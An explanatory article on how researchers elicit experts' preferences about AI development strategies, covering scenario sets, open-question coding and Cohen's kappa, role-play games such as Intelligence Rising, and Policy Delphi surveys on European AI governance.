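# Expert preferences for AI development strategies in scenario forecasting

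## Scenarios, forecasts and preferences

Expert preferences for AI development strategies are experts' views on how people ought to develop artificial intelligence, including how fast to develop it, who should control it, and who should have a say in the decisions. Researchers who study the future of AI have mostly asked experts what will happen and when. In a smaller group of studies, researchers also ask what the experts want, often after showing them descriptions of several possible futures. No single survey covers the whole subject. One study may cover the pace of development and another whether rival developers should compete openly or work under central control, so understanding what experts want requires reading several studies together.

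Researchers call these described futures scenarios. A scenario gives people something definite to judge or make forecasts about, but is not itself a prediction. The classic account comes from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two American futurists of the 1960s, who wrote that a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged" (Hudson Institute, *The use of scenarios*). When critics complained that scenarios lose touch with reality, Kahn and Wiener answered that scenarios should not be used to make predictions and that even an unrealistic one can help a discussion. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) collected the field's many rival definitions and kept what they share: a future setting, outside forces, a plausible course of events, and the form of a story. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, also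 count some forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they admit that Kahn and Wiener would have objected.

### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario writers usually produce more than one scenario. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has reviewed scenario methods for AI, describes a common method in which writers choose two uncertain features of the world, pick two extremes for each, and combine them into a grid of four futures. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses two such features to guide readers through the larger set of scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

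One axis is the speed of progress. At the fast end, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI systems automate AI research and capabilities grow rapidly towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. At the gradual end, progress levels off and narrower systems for particular uses take over. The other axis is concentration, which runs from one dominant developer (centralised) to several competing ones (decentralised).

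The map has five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. It either becomes a cheap, familiar tool, or someone strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and sets off a wave of automated hacking. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. They either mainly transform the labour market or grow strong enough to make governments back down. In Diplomacy, an alarming incident pushes states to cooperate. In one ending, a worldwide licensing regime makes AI safe but lets a few licensed firms corner the market. In the other, trust erodes and the pause becomes unstable. Arms Race leads either to war between the United States and China or to a long, polarised stand-off. In Takeoff, self-improving AI systems drive very rapid growth, and one ending has developers spread around the world.

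Plateau's happy and unhappy endings share the same opening years, so a respondent who says "I would like Plateau" has told the researcher rather little about their preferences.

Özcan and colleagues treat the map as a rough guide to where the scenarios stand, not as the basis for the set. The Centre for Future Generations team started with 25 factors that might change a major policy or investment decision, then cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. "Clear front-runner", for example, means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and "multilateral AI safety agreement" means a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. The nine questions give 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out those that looked inconsistent,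 implausible or irrelevant to policy (an arms race without automated AI research, for instance) and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts, and the team added the stand-off in Arms Race because reviewers doubted that rivalry had to end in open conflict.

The team asked the twenty experts whether the storylines were plausible and what was missing. They did not set out to learn which future the experts would choose. They considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

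### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Futures researchers have long distinguished between what might happen and what people want to happen. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler wrote that every society faces probable futures, possible futures and "a conflict over preferable futures". He thought that the probable called for a science, the possible for an art and the preferable for a politics. The literature usually credits the three classes to Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, citing *The Futures Field* (Amara, 1974). The futurist Andrew Curry, in an essay reprinted by The Good Men Project, finds this odd because Amara's paper mentions the idea only in a diagram. Curry suspects that Amara made little of it because Toffler's readers already knew it. The sociologist Wendell Bell later defined the purpose of futures studies as exploring, evaluating and proposing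 "possible, probable and preferable futures", a definition that Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller quote. Voros (2017) notes that futurists still use the three classes.

Roughly, forecasters work on the probable, scenario writers on the possible, and goal-setters on the preferable. Börjeson and colleagues reorganized this scheme around what a user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. They also divided the first group, predictive studies, into forecasts and "what if" studies, according to the arts and research network FoAM's notes on *scenario methods*.

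### Four questions about one project

The distinction between forecasts and "what if" studies is useful, and preferences need a similar one, because a person can think an outcome would be good without thinking that anyone should try to bring it about. These two distinctions give four questions, and a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a good test case for them.

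AGI is, broadly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary, and forecasts of when it will arrive vary with them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked about two similar-sounding targets. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

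As for the project, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a version they call the US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The questions then look like this:

| Question | Put to a government-run AGI project | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Will the US government be running an AGI project by the end of 2030? | A forecast, which anyone can check when the date arrives |
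| What will happen if X? | If it is running one, how likely is a war with China by 2035? | A conditional forecast, which anyone can check only if the project goes ahead |
| What is desirable? | How good or bad would it be for such a project to exist? | A desirability rating, which no later event can prove right or wrong |
| What should be done? | Should Congress pay for one? | Stated support: yes, no or unsure |

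A person can think a US government AI project is very likely and still detest the idea. Conditional forecasts are easier to mistake for preferences. Someone who expects the government to take over AI development only during a crisis with China will give a high probability of war if there is a project, without believing that the project would cause the war. A researcher would be wrong to read that forecast as a judgment of the policy.

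Whether an expert finds a project desirable is an equally poor guide to whether they think it should go ahead. An expert may dislike the project but back it because a Chinese one looks worse. Another may like the idea of a single, careful public laboratory but vote against funding it because the attempt would start a race. The amount of attention experts give a project can also be misleading. Barnett and Scher judge the project unacceptably dangerous and urge governments to do something else, yet they give it a long chapter of research questions, including how to measure the American lead, which safety research to have ready, and how the project's leaders could recognise that they ought to stop.

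Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions, because they also bring their own values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. A venture capitalist and a government official, for example, may weigh security against innovation differently. They also argue that officials have underused forecasts partly because a bare figure, such as a 20 per cent chance of some event, gives them little indication of whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking more conditional questions. That would help with the second row of the table, but not the third or fourth.

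### Preferences that go beyond a scenario

If a researcher shows an expert five scenarios and asks for a favourite, the answer is a preference among those five. It may not apply to other scenarios, because the expert's view on one feature can depend on the rest of the scenario. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a person who might prefer AGI in about twenty years to AGI in about five, and prefer making AI safe to be easy rather than hard. If safety does turn out to be easy, the same person might want AGI sooner.

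Other preferences are meant to hold whichever scenario comes true. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI development and halt it on demand. They argue that even people who doubt that AI could escape human control should want this, because it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical upheaval. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some futures and fail in others, so strategists choosing among them still need forecasts of which futures are likelier.

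An expert may also prefer a future that none of the scenarios describes. When the Centre for Future Generations filtered its scenarios, the team dropped the combination in which developers release powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download) and no large-scale misuse follows. The team says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. This is a sensible way to shorten the list for stress-testing a policy, but it would be a serious fault in a survey of what experts want. An expert who favours open release and thinks that society can handle it would not find that future among the ten endings. Only an open question, or a box marked "none of these", would reveal that preference.

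Scenario sets also go out of date. In the Plateau storyline, AI models are still making mistakes on basic reasoning tasks in 2026. By June of that year, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of a set first developed in 2023, described AI as having already transformed software development and cybersecurity. An expert's preference for one of the older storylines is now hard to interpret, but the reasons behind it are still usable if they were recorded.

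### Whose preference it is

Some scenario authors say which scenario they prefer. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the default result of building superhuman AI soon. Besides the US National Project, they describe three trajectories. In Light-Touch, private companies continue developing AI with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, states keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually agree on a worldwide moratorium. Barnett and Scher say they prefer this last trajectory. They rate each one for loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in (a lasting global dictatorship, for instance), and Off Switch and Halt is the only one with no "high" ratings, while the National Project has three.

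This comparison is best read as an argument, since the same two people chose the trajectories, described them, rated them and decided which was best. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Their conclusion depends heavily on the ratings for loss of control. A reader who thinks that risk is small would rate it differently, and the drawbacks of halting would then count for far more.

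An elicited preference is what a respondent says they want when a researcher asks in a structured way. The researcher writes the options, which can bias the result, but many people answer the same question and none has to defend a scenario of their own. Methods range from interviews to Delphi studies, which are anonymous surveys where participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. Taking part in a scenario project does not amount to stating a preference. Petrini and Erkers, who drew on expert interviews to write two AI scenarios for the Foresight Institute, warn readers not to take the results as endorsements by the people they list.

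These studies define "expert" differently. The 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite went to researchers who had published papers on AI. The Centre for Future Generations invited people from academia, civil society and government with knowledge of subjects such as Chinese AI policy and biological risk, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. Some forecasting studies add superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments but may have no special knowledge of AI. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks for months, and the experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI stayed much higher.

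Time will eventually show which group made better forecasts, but not which had better preferences. An AI researcher may know better than most people how a faster pace would affect safety work, and that knowledge is relevant to the conditional question. But it doesn't give the researcher special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Toffler made this objection in *Future Shock*, after President Nixon had given the study of national goals to a small technical staff. He thought such experts could usefully compile proposals, but that assemblies of ordinary citizens should choose among them, with technical staff explaining what each option would cost.

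## Open questions, interviews and role-play

If a researcher lists five possible futures and adds a "none of these" option, few people will use it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* compares two versions of a question that pollsters asked after the 2008 American presidential election about which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. Some voters heard five issues, including the economy, and were free to name another, while others answered in their own words. Among those who heard the list, 58 per cent chose the economy and only 8 per cent named an issue that was not on it. Among those who had no list, the figures were 35 and 43 per cent.

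Neither version gives the true figure, because a list also reminds people of things they care about but had not thought of. Open questions, interviews and role-playing games let people come up with their own options, but somebody then has to interpret what they said or did.

### Asking the question and sorting the answers

Open questions meant to collect preferences have to ask experts what they want. Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) combines ratings from 301 experts, who expected mostly negative change in nine of 12 human traits, with 228 pages of written answers. But the written question was about how AI might affect those traits. An expert who answers that people will think less deeply is making a forecast, and a coder who files that answer under "slow AI down" adds a preference the expert didn't state.

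Pew's researchers usually put open questions near the start of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions.

In an interview, the researcher can ask follow-up questions. If an expert says "slow down", the interviewer can ask whether that means all AI or only the most capable systems, and whether the expert would still want it if a rival country carried on. With a written survey, the researcher has only the original answer, if the expert gives one at all. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that between 3 per cent and just over 50 per cent of people on its American panel leave an open question unanswered, depending on the question. However, people are more inclined to give socially acceptable answers when an interviewer is present.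 An expert who works for an AI company may find it easier to criticise the industry's pace on an anonymous form.

The researcher then reads a batch of answers, drafts categories (called codes) and writes a rule for applying each one. A good rule also covers what does not count. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised "what if" stories make distant policy risks feel closer, has a code for participants whose existing belief was strengthened by the task. The code includes answers such as "It confirmed what I thought", but not "It didn't change my attitude" with no reason given. The researchers used a language model to do the coding and had it copy the exact words that justified each decision so that a person could check them. For AI preferences, a similar rule might apply the code "open competition" when a respondent wants several rival developers, but not when the respondent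 merely expects them.

### Do two coders agree?

Even with good rules, two people can read the same sentence differently, so researchers often have two coders sort the answers independently and compare the results. In an invented example, 50 experts answer the question "How would you most like companies and governments to develop AI?" and the coders sort their answers into three categories.

| Answer | Coder A | Coder B |
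|---|---|---|
| "Every year of delay costs lives that better medicine would save." | Rapid development | Rapid development |
| "No one company or government should own this." | Open competition | Open competition |
| "Countries that will live with the results need a seat at the table." | A voice in decisions | A voice in decisions |
| "Stop holding the labs back and let them fight it out." | Rapid development | Open competition |
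| "Publish the models, so that outsiders can object in time." | A voice in decisions | Open competition |

A real set of codes would also need one for the answer "Stop until somebody can control it", which fits none of the three. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all 50 answers fit one of the three codes. The next table shows how often each pair of decisions occurred.

| | B: rapid development | B: open competition | B: a voice in decisions | A's total |
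|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rapid development | 17 | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| A: open competition | 1 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| A: a voice in decisions | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| B's total | 18 | 20 | 12 | 50 |

The coders agree on the 17 + 12 + 11 = 40 answers along the diagonal, so their percentage agreement is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. This figure overstates how reliably they code, because two people who sorted the answers at random would agree on some of them.

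Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Coder A put 44 per cent of the answers under rapid development and coder B put 36 per cent there, so by chance alone both would choose it for 0.44 × 0.36, or about 16 per cent of answers. The same sum gives about 11 per cent for open competition (0.28 × 0.40) and 7 per cent for a voice in decisions (0.28 × 0.24). Chance agreement is therefore about 34 per cent in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

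κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Negative values are possible but rare.

Whether 0.70 is good enough depends on the guideline. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, cites a well-known scale that classes 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but also cites guidelines that set the minimum at 0.8. Doctors use the same scale to compare their readings of scans, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of broken shoulders, calls the scale's categories arbitrary.

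The totals in the example are more worrying than the kappa. Although the coders agree on four answers in five, coder A finds that experts prefer rapid development to open competition by 22 answers to 14, while coder B finds that they prefer open competition by 20 to 18. The difference comes mostly from the five answers like "let them fight it out", which express both preferences. The researcher can allow two codes per answer, or write a rule about which takes priority, and then have the coders start again. Having the coders settle their differences by discussion is riskier. Halpin warns that one coder may give in to the other, or that the more senior one may decide, and high agreement calculated after such a discussion partly reflects seniority.

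Kappa can also be low when the coders agree on nearly everything. Suppose the coders check 50 answers for any mention of the rights of future generations. They agree that 44 do not mention it and that one does, and they disagree about five. That is 90 per cent agreement, but because the code is so rare, chance alone would produce about 87 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.23. This is a serious nuisance for researchers looking for unusual preferences, which produce rare codes. They would inform readers better by publishing the disputed answers than by reporting either number.

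A high kappa does not prove that the coders are right. Two coders who both work on AI safety may read "careful development" as a call for delay and agree perfectly, yet misunderstand a respondent who only wanted more testing. Halpin argues that researchers who care only about consistency within their own team should not calculate agreement statistics, because they can create an illusion of rigour. A harder test is whether someone who did not help write the codes can apply them and get the same results.

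### Turning answers into options

Once the codes are settled, the researcher can use the most common ones as the options in a closed question for a much larger group. Pew describes this as a way to make the options match what people actually think. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts and forecasters, has similarly used free-text answers to develop forecasting questions.

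The label on an option can change how many people choose it. In January 2002, Pew asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34 per cent chose foreign policy. When the pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52 per cent chose it. An option called "open competition" would very likely attract more support than one called "an AI race", though a coder might have filed the same answers under either label.

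The option "open competition" is also ambiguous. It could mean many rival companies or freely downloadable models, and an expert may want one without the other. Pew advises asking about one thing at a time, which here means splitting the option in two. The wording should also mention each option's drawbacks. In January 2003, 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43 per cent did when the question added that it might mean thousands of American casualties. Someone who answers an open question with "faster" has not said what they would give up for speed, but researchers can ask about that in a closed question.

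### Two futures built from interviews

Petrini and Erkers based their scenarios for the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project (2025) on interviews with researchers, technologists and institutional decision-makers, and took their drafts through several rounds of feedback. The result was two hopeful futures for 2035. (The project has no connection with the similarly named workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute organised.)

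In the Tool AI future, developers build powerful systems that assist people and stay under their control, and avoid systems that combine very general abilities with the freedom to act alone. Petrini and Erkers wanted to explore whether such tools, many of them narrow, could deliver much of what people hope to get from AGI. The other future is named after d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), an idea promoted by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It requires developers to work in many independent groups that coordinate from the bottom up, to protect privacy in the infrastructure they build, and to design in defences from the beginning.

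The coders in the invented example would be unable to classify these futures. An expert who answered "d/acc" would belong in all three categories, because d/acc calls for acceleration, decentralisation and democracy. Supporters of Tool AI may want very fast progress on tools for medicine or science and none towards AGI, so they would have no good answer to "faster or slower?" Interviews are good at bringing out preferences like these, which are more about the kind of AI people build than how fast they build it.

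AI Pathways does not show how many experts hold such preferences. In its launch post, the Foresight Institute says it chose the two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail. It lists 13 contributors for each, with no name on both lists, so no single group compared the two. Buterin is on the d/acc list, along with two people from the Foresight Institute. A listed contributor did not necessarily endorse the scenario, and may have spent the whole interview explaining why it would fail.

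Anthony Aguirre, one of the Tool AI contributors, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* is better evidence of what he wants than his contribution, because in it he argues in his own name for purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability and limits on access. Erkers has also discussed how the two futures might be combined, according to the notes to the institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). A survey that made experts choose one future would not identify those who wanted both.

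The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, to publish questions about milestones in each future. The questions stay open until 2030. The institute also offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments. The forecasts may show which future looks more achievable, but the comments are more likely to reveal preferences if someone codes them.

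### Choices made in a role

In a role-playing game, participants act in a situation instead of answering questions about it. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team divides its research capacity among AI projects and takes up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, in public or in secret. A facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play, and drew on them in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

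When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI in the game, roughly at the level of AGI or beyond, the facilitator almost always gave the team an explicit option to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever waited, though many of the players had a background in AI safety.

The game cannot show that even cautious experts want rapid development once they are winning, because players' moves may not reflect their own preferences. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version in which players were told to pursue their role's goals, within realistic limits. The later version added formal conditions for victory. A player who would personally deploy the system makes the same move as one who is horrified by it but thinks a real chief executive would go ahead. Cautious moves are just as ambiguous. In almost every game somebody championed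 AI safety, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the player's own views or a cynical attempt to gain influence.

Roles can affect players' forecasts as well as their moves. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. The discussion after a game, when players step out of their roles, is a better time to ask what they want. Even then, the game may have changed their minds, which is part of its purpose. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality so that players would take fast progress seriously, though real progress later turned out surprisingly close to the game's. To separate players' own views from their roles, a researcher could question them privately before and after the game, or have the same person play several roles. Someone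 who slows development both as the American president and as the head of a Chinese company is probably expressing their own view. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a separate study will use surveys and interviews to assess the game's effect on players.

Role-play is better evidence of how people expect institutions to behave under pressure. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts predicted the outcomes of conflicts poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, while groups who acted out the conflicts did much better. Some games of Intelligence Rising produced a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. After seeing this, an expert who favours a treaty might also want strict verification, or might stop wanting the treaty. *Wargames as Data*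 (2023), a paper on games about cyber conflict, argues more generally that surveys leave out strategic interaction and that players, unlike survey respondents, face the consequences of their decisions. This makes games better for testing a preference, though the consequences affect only the player's role and end with the game.

The design of the game also limits which preferences can appear. The early free-form games included teams that neither built advanced AI nor regulated it directly, but the designers found that these teams could do little and seldom changed the outcome. The later game therefore has only the four powerful teams. Startups enter as outside shocks, and the designers say they found the rise of companies promoting open models hard to represent. A player who wanted open competition, or a voice for smaller countries, would have no team through which to pursue it, much as someone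 answering from a closed list cannot choose an option it omits.

Facilitators also have a lot of influence. Three people helped to design Intelligence Rising, ran all 43 games and decided what each unusual action led to. They also supplied the study's data. Each wrote down what they had learned, with the help of record forms that covered only 17 of the games, and the three then sorted their notes into clusters together. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any games, led that session, but there were no independent coders and no agreement figure. The paper acknowledges most of these problems. Its clearest statement of a preference comes from the three facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States. They write that over the years they became more willing to accept China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because they consider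 a global catastrophe far worse.

### What small groups are good for

Foresight's 26 contributors and the Intelligence Rising players came by invitation or through professional networks. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI, but all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain. The participants' preferences therefore cannot show what share of AI experts want slower development.

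A small group can be enough to find out which preferences exist. One interview with a supporter of Tool AI would show that a survey offering only "faster", "slower" and "about the same" leaves out at least one preference. Open-ended role-play can add more. Avin and colleagues describe games that turned to religion, new social movements and how to share the wealth from AI, subjects that a survey writer focused on speed and competition might never have included.

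Researchers commonly stop interviewing at saturation, the point when new interviews no longer produce new codes. Saturation can come early when participants belong to one network, because they have read the same essays and argued with one another for years. A researcher who wants a fuller list of codes would do better to use the last few interviews for people whom no earlier participant would have recommended.

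## Rating desirability and probability separately

Interviews and games can reveal preferences that a survey writer would have missed, but they give experts few chances to respond to one another in their own names or in private. Delphi studies are designed to let experts respond to one another through anonymous surveys, in which participants may revise their answers after seeing the group's. In a variant called the Policy Delphi, experts also rate each proposal's desirability separately from its feasibility or likelihood, so that the researcher can distinguish hopes from forecasts.

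### How a Delphi study works

Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, define Delphi loosely as a way of structuring a group's communication so that the group can deal with a complex problem. They avoid a stricter definition because it would have excluded at least one contributor to the book. Most Delphi studies include feedback on individual answers, a summary of the group's view, a chance to revise, and some anonymity.

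*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) followed the usual steps. The researchers recruited 272 experts and in September 2025 asked them to rate 24 risks and, if they wished, explain their ratings. The researchers plotted the ratings as histograms and anonymised and summarised the explanations. In October they sent these to the experts, along with a form that already contained each expert's earlier ratings, which the expert could change. In November they repeated the process with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

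In the textbook version, the rounds continue until the answers stabilize. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), researchers seldom repeat the questions more than once or twice, and they often ask for a single number without written reasons.

Anonymity is meant to prevent some common committee problems. Turoff mentions forceful members who take over, junior members who won't contradict a superior, and people who can't abandon a position after defending it in public. But anonymous panellists can still feel pressure to agree. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* describes a bandwagon effect, in which panellists move towards the emerging majority and make agreement look stronger than it is.

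That is a particular problem when the questions are about preferences. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Their experts disagreed about who was exposed to each risk, which better evidence could in principle settle. They also disagreed about whether companies that supply data or computing power should be responsible for certain risks, which depends largely on how one assigns blame. Experts who converge on a factual question may be getting closer to the truth, and events may eventually show whether they were. But if they converge on what is desirable, the final ratings would look the same whether they had learned something about the consequences or simply given in.

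### Turoff's Policy Delphi

Murray Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 to bring out disagreement. Earlier Delphi studies had mostly sought consensus among similar experts on technical questions. In a 1975 book chapter, he wrote that on a policy issue "there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate what an option would do, but an issue that analysis could settle would no longer be a policy issue. Whoever commissions a Policy Delphi wants the panel to present all the options, with the best arguments for and against each, rather than make the decision.

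Turoff divides the work into six phases. The organisers state the issue, list the options, collect the panel's initial positions, ask for the reasons behind any disagreement, have the panel evaluate those reasons, and have it reconsider the options. The full process takes five rounds, but most organisers need only three or four because they list the obvious options themselves and ask for reasons from the start. Turoff warns against stopping too early, because people with strong views tend to assume in the second round that their opponents haven't understood the problem and that a few comments will correct them. They start to choose their words with care only in the third round, when they see that their opponents have arguments of their own.

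Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility. They also rate how important each supporting argument is and how confident they are in it. Turoff defines each point on the scales. A "very desirable" option is worth adopting on its own merits, while a "desirable" one is justifiable only along with something else. A "definitely feasible" option needs no further research, faces no political roadblocks and is acceptable to the public. Panellists may decline to judge, but they cannot choose a neutral rating, because Turoff thought neutral answers contributed little to a policy debate.

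With two scales, an expert can call a worldwide pause in AI development very desirable and definitely unfeasible. Turoff found that such mismatches usually provoked a lot of discussion and sometimes led the panel to new options.

Many later studies ask experts how probable a policy is instead of how feasible it is. A government could set up a citizens' panel on AI fairly easily, but an expert might still think it very unlikely to do so. A low probability rating may therefore reflect doubt that politicians will act, even if the expert considers the policy practical.

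In 1970, the US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND used the method to study civil defence. Panellists circled "should" or "should not" within some statements, and the organisers asked them to write the strongest arguments for each side. The panellists began with about 70 items and produced roughly eight times as much material as they had received. This volume of material is one reason organisers are tempted to cut later rounds.

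### How to tell agreement from two opposed camps

Researchers usually summarise a panel's ratings with the median and the interquartile range. The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. The interquartile range is the difference between the ratings one quarter and three quarters of the way through that order, so it shows how spread out the middle half of the ratings is. Researchers may also report the share of experts whose ratings reached a threshold, such as 4 on a five-point scale.

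In an invented example, three panels of 20 experts rate a single international AGI project from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable).

| Panel | Ratings | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Share choosing 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 fours, 4 threes | 3.8 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 14 fives, 6 ones | 3.8 | 5 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 16 fives, 4 ones | 4.2 | 5 | 0 | 80% |

Panels A and B have the same mean, but the experts in panel A mildly like the project or don't mind it, while panel B consists of 14 enthusiasts and six people who gave it the lowest possible rating. The median makes panel B look more enthusiastic than panel A, and only the interquartile range reveals the split. In panel C, the interquartile range doesn't reveal the split either, because the opponents make up less than a quarter of the panel. The range is zero, as it would be if everyone agreed, and the mean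 is the highest of the three.

Saeri and colleagues use a stricter test for their ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, reporting consensus only if at least 90 per cent of the ratings are within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent are exactly on it. Panel A would pass this test, but Panel C would fail because only 80 per cent of its ratings are within one point of 5. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* is more lenient, accepting an interquartile range of up to two points on a ten-point scale. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* uses simulations to compare nine measures of consensus.

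Turoff also describes a measure of polarisation from the planning researcher Jerry Schneider, which adds up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. If panel B's enthusiasts were all government officials and its opponents all worked for AI companies, the result would be 4, the highest possible for two groups. If officials and company staff were equally split, it would be 0, although the panel as a whole would be just as divided. The measure can detect only divisions between the subgroups chosen for comparison. Publishing how many people chose each rating is simpler.

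### What European experts wanted and expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) reports a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. The first-round panel had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and two people from industry. Only one person from industry answered the second round.

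In the first round, the experts rated each of eight statements from 1 to 5 for probability and, separately, for desirability. The table gives the average scores, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar ways to take part | 2.82 | 4.14 |
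| Public infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger, more capable models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 2.64 | 1.86 |
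| AI develops too fast for governments, leaving regulatory gaps | 4.18 | 1.67 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a desirability-probability gap. They conclude that the experts saw the interventions they most wanted, global governance and citizen participation, as the most improbable. The averages support a milder conclusion. Both proposals averaged just under 3 for probability, where 3 is neutral. Six of the 22 experts thought robust global governance likely, eight were neutral and eight thought it unlikely, so the panel strongly wanted it but was unsure whether it would happen. The experts thought severe restrictions on large models less probable than either proposal, though they wanted them much less. The widest gap is in the last row, where 81 per cent thought AI likely to outpace governments and 86 per cent thought this undesirable.

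The statement in the last row combines a fast pace of AI development with the regulatory gaps that follow from it, so experts who rated it undesirable do not necessarily prefer slower AI. An expert who wanted both rapid progress and competent regulators would give the same rating. Turoff advised splitting compound statements for this reason. The statement on restricting large models comes closer to measuring a preference about pace. Ten experts thought such restrictions desirable, five thought them undesirable, and six were neutral.

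Ojanen and colleagues measure consensus by adding the shares for two neighbouring ratings. They call consensus high if the total is above 80 per cent, medium above 70 and low above 60. They report a high consensus that severe restrictions on models were "neutral to unlikely". However, half of the experts counted in that total had chosen the neutral rating, which Turoff would not have offered them.

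Citizen participation came last when the experts had to rank five priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts like democratic input but prefer technical measures if they must choose. The evidence for this is thin, because the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, and random ranking would have put them all at about 3. Some experts also complained that many options seemed equally important, and the team dropped ranking questions from the second round.

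In that round the experts rated the importance of more specific measures and said whether they agreed with various policies. Four in five disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself. Two-thirds rated having enough money and staff to enforce the AI Act as very important for keeping the law up to date, the most support any measure received. Opinion was more divided on a new international scientific body, which had a median importance rating of 4 out of 5 but an interquartile range of 3. The question gave as examples an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews other people's research, and one of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which does its own. An expert might well want one and not the other.

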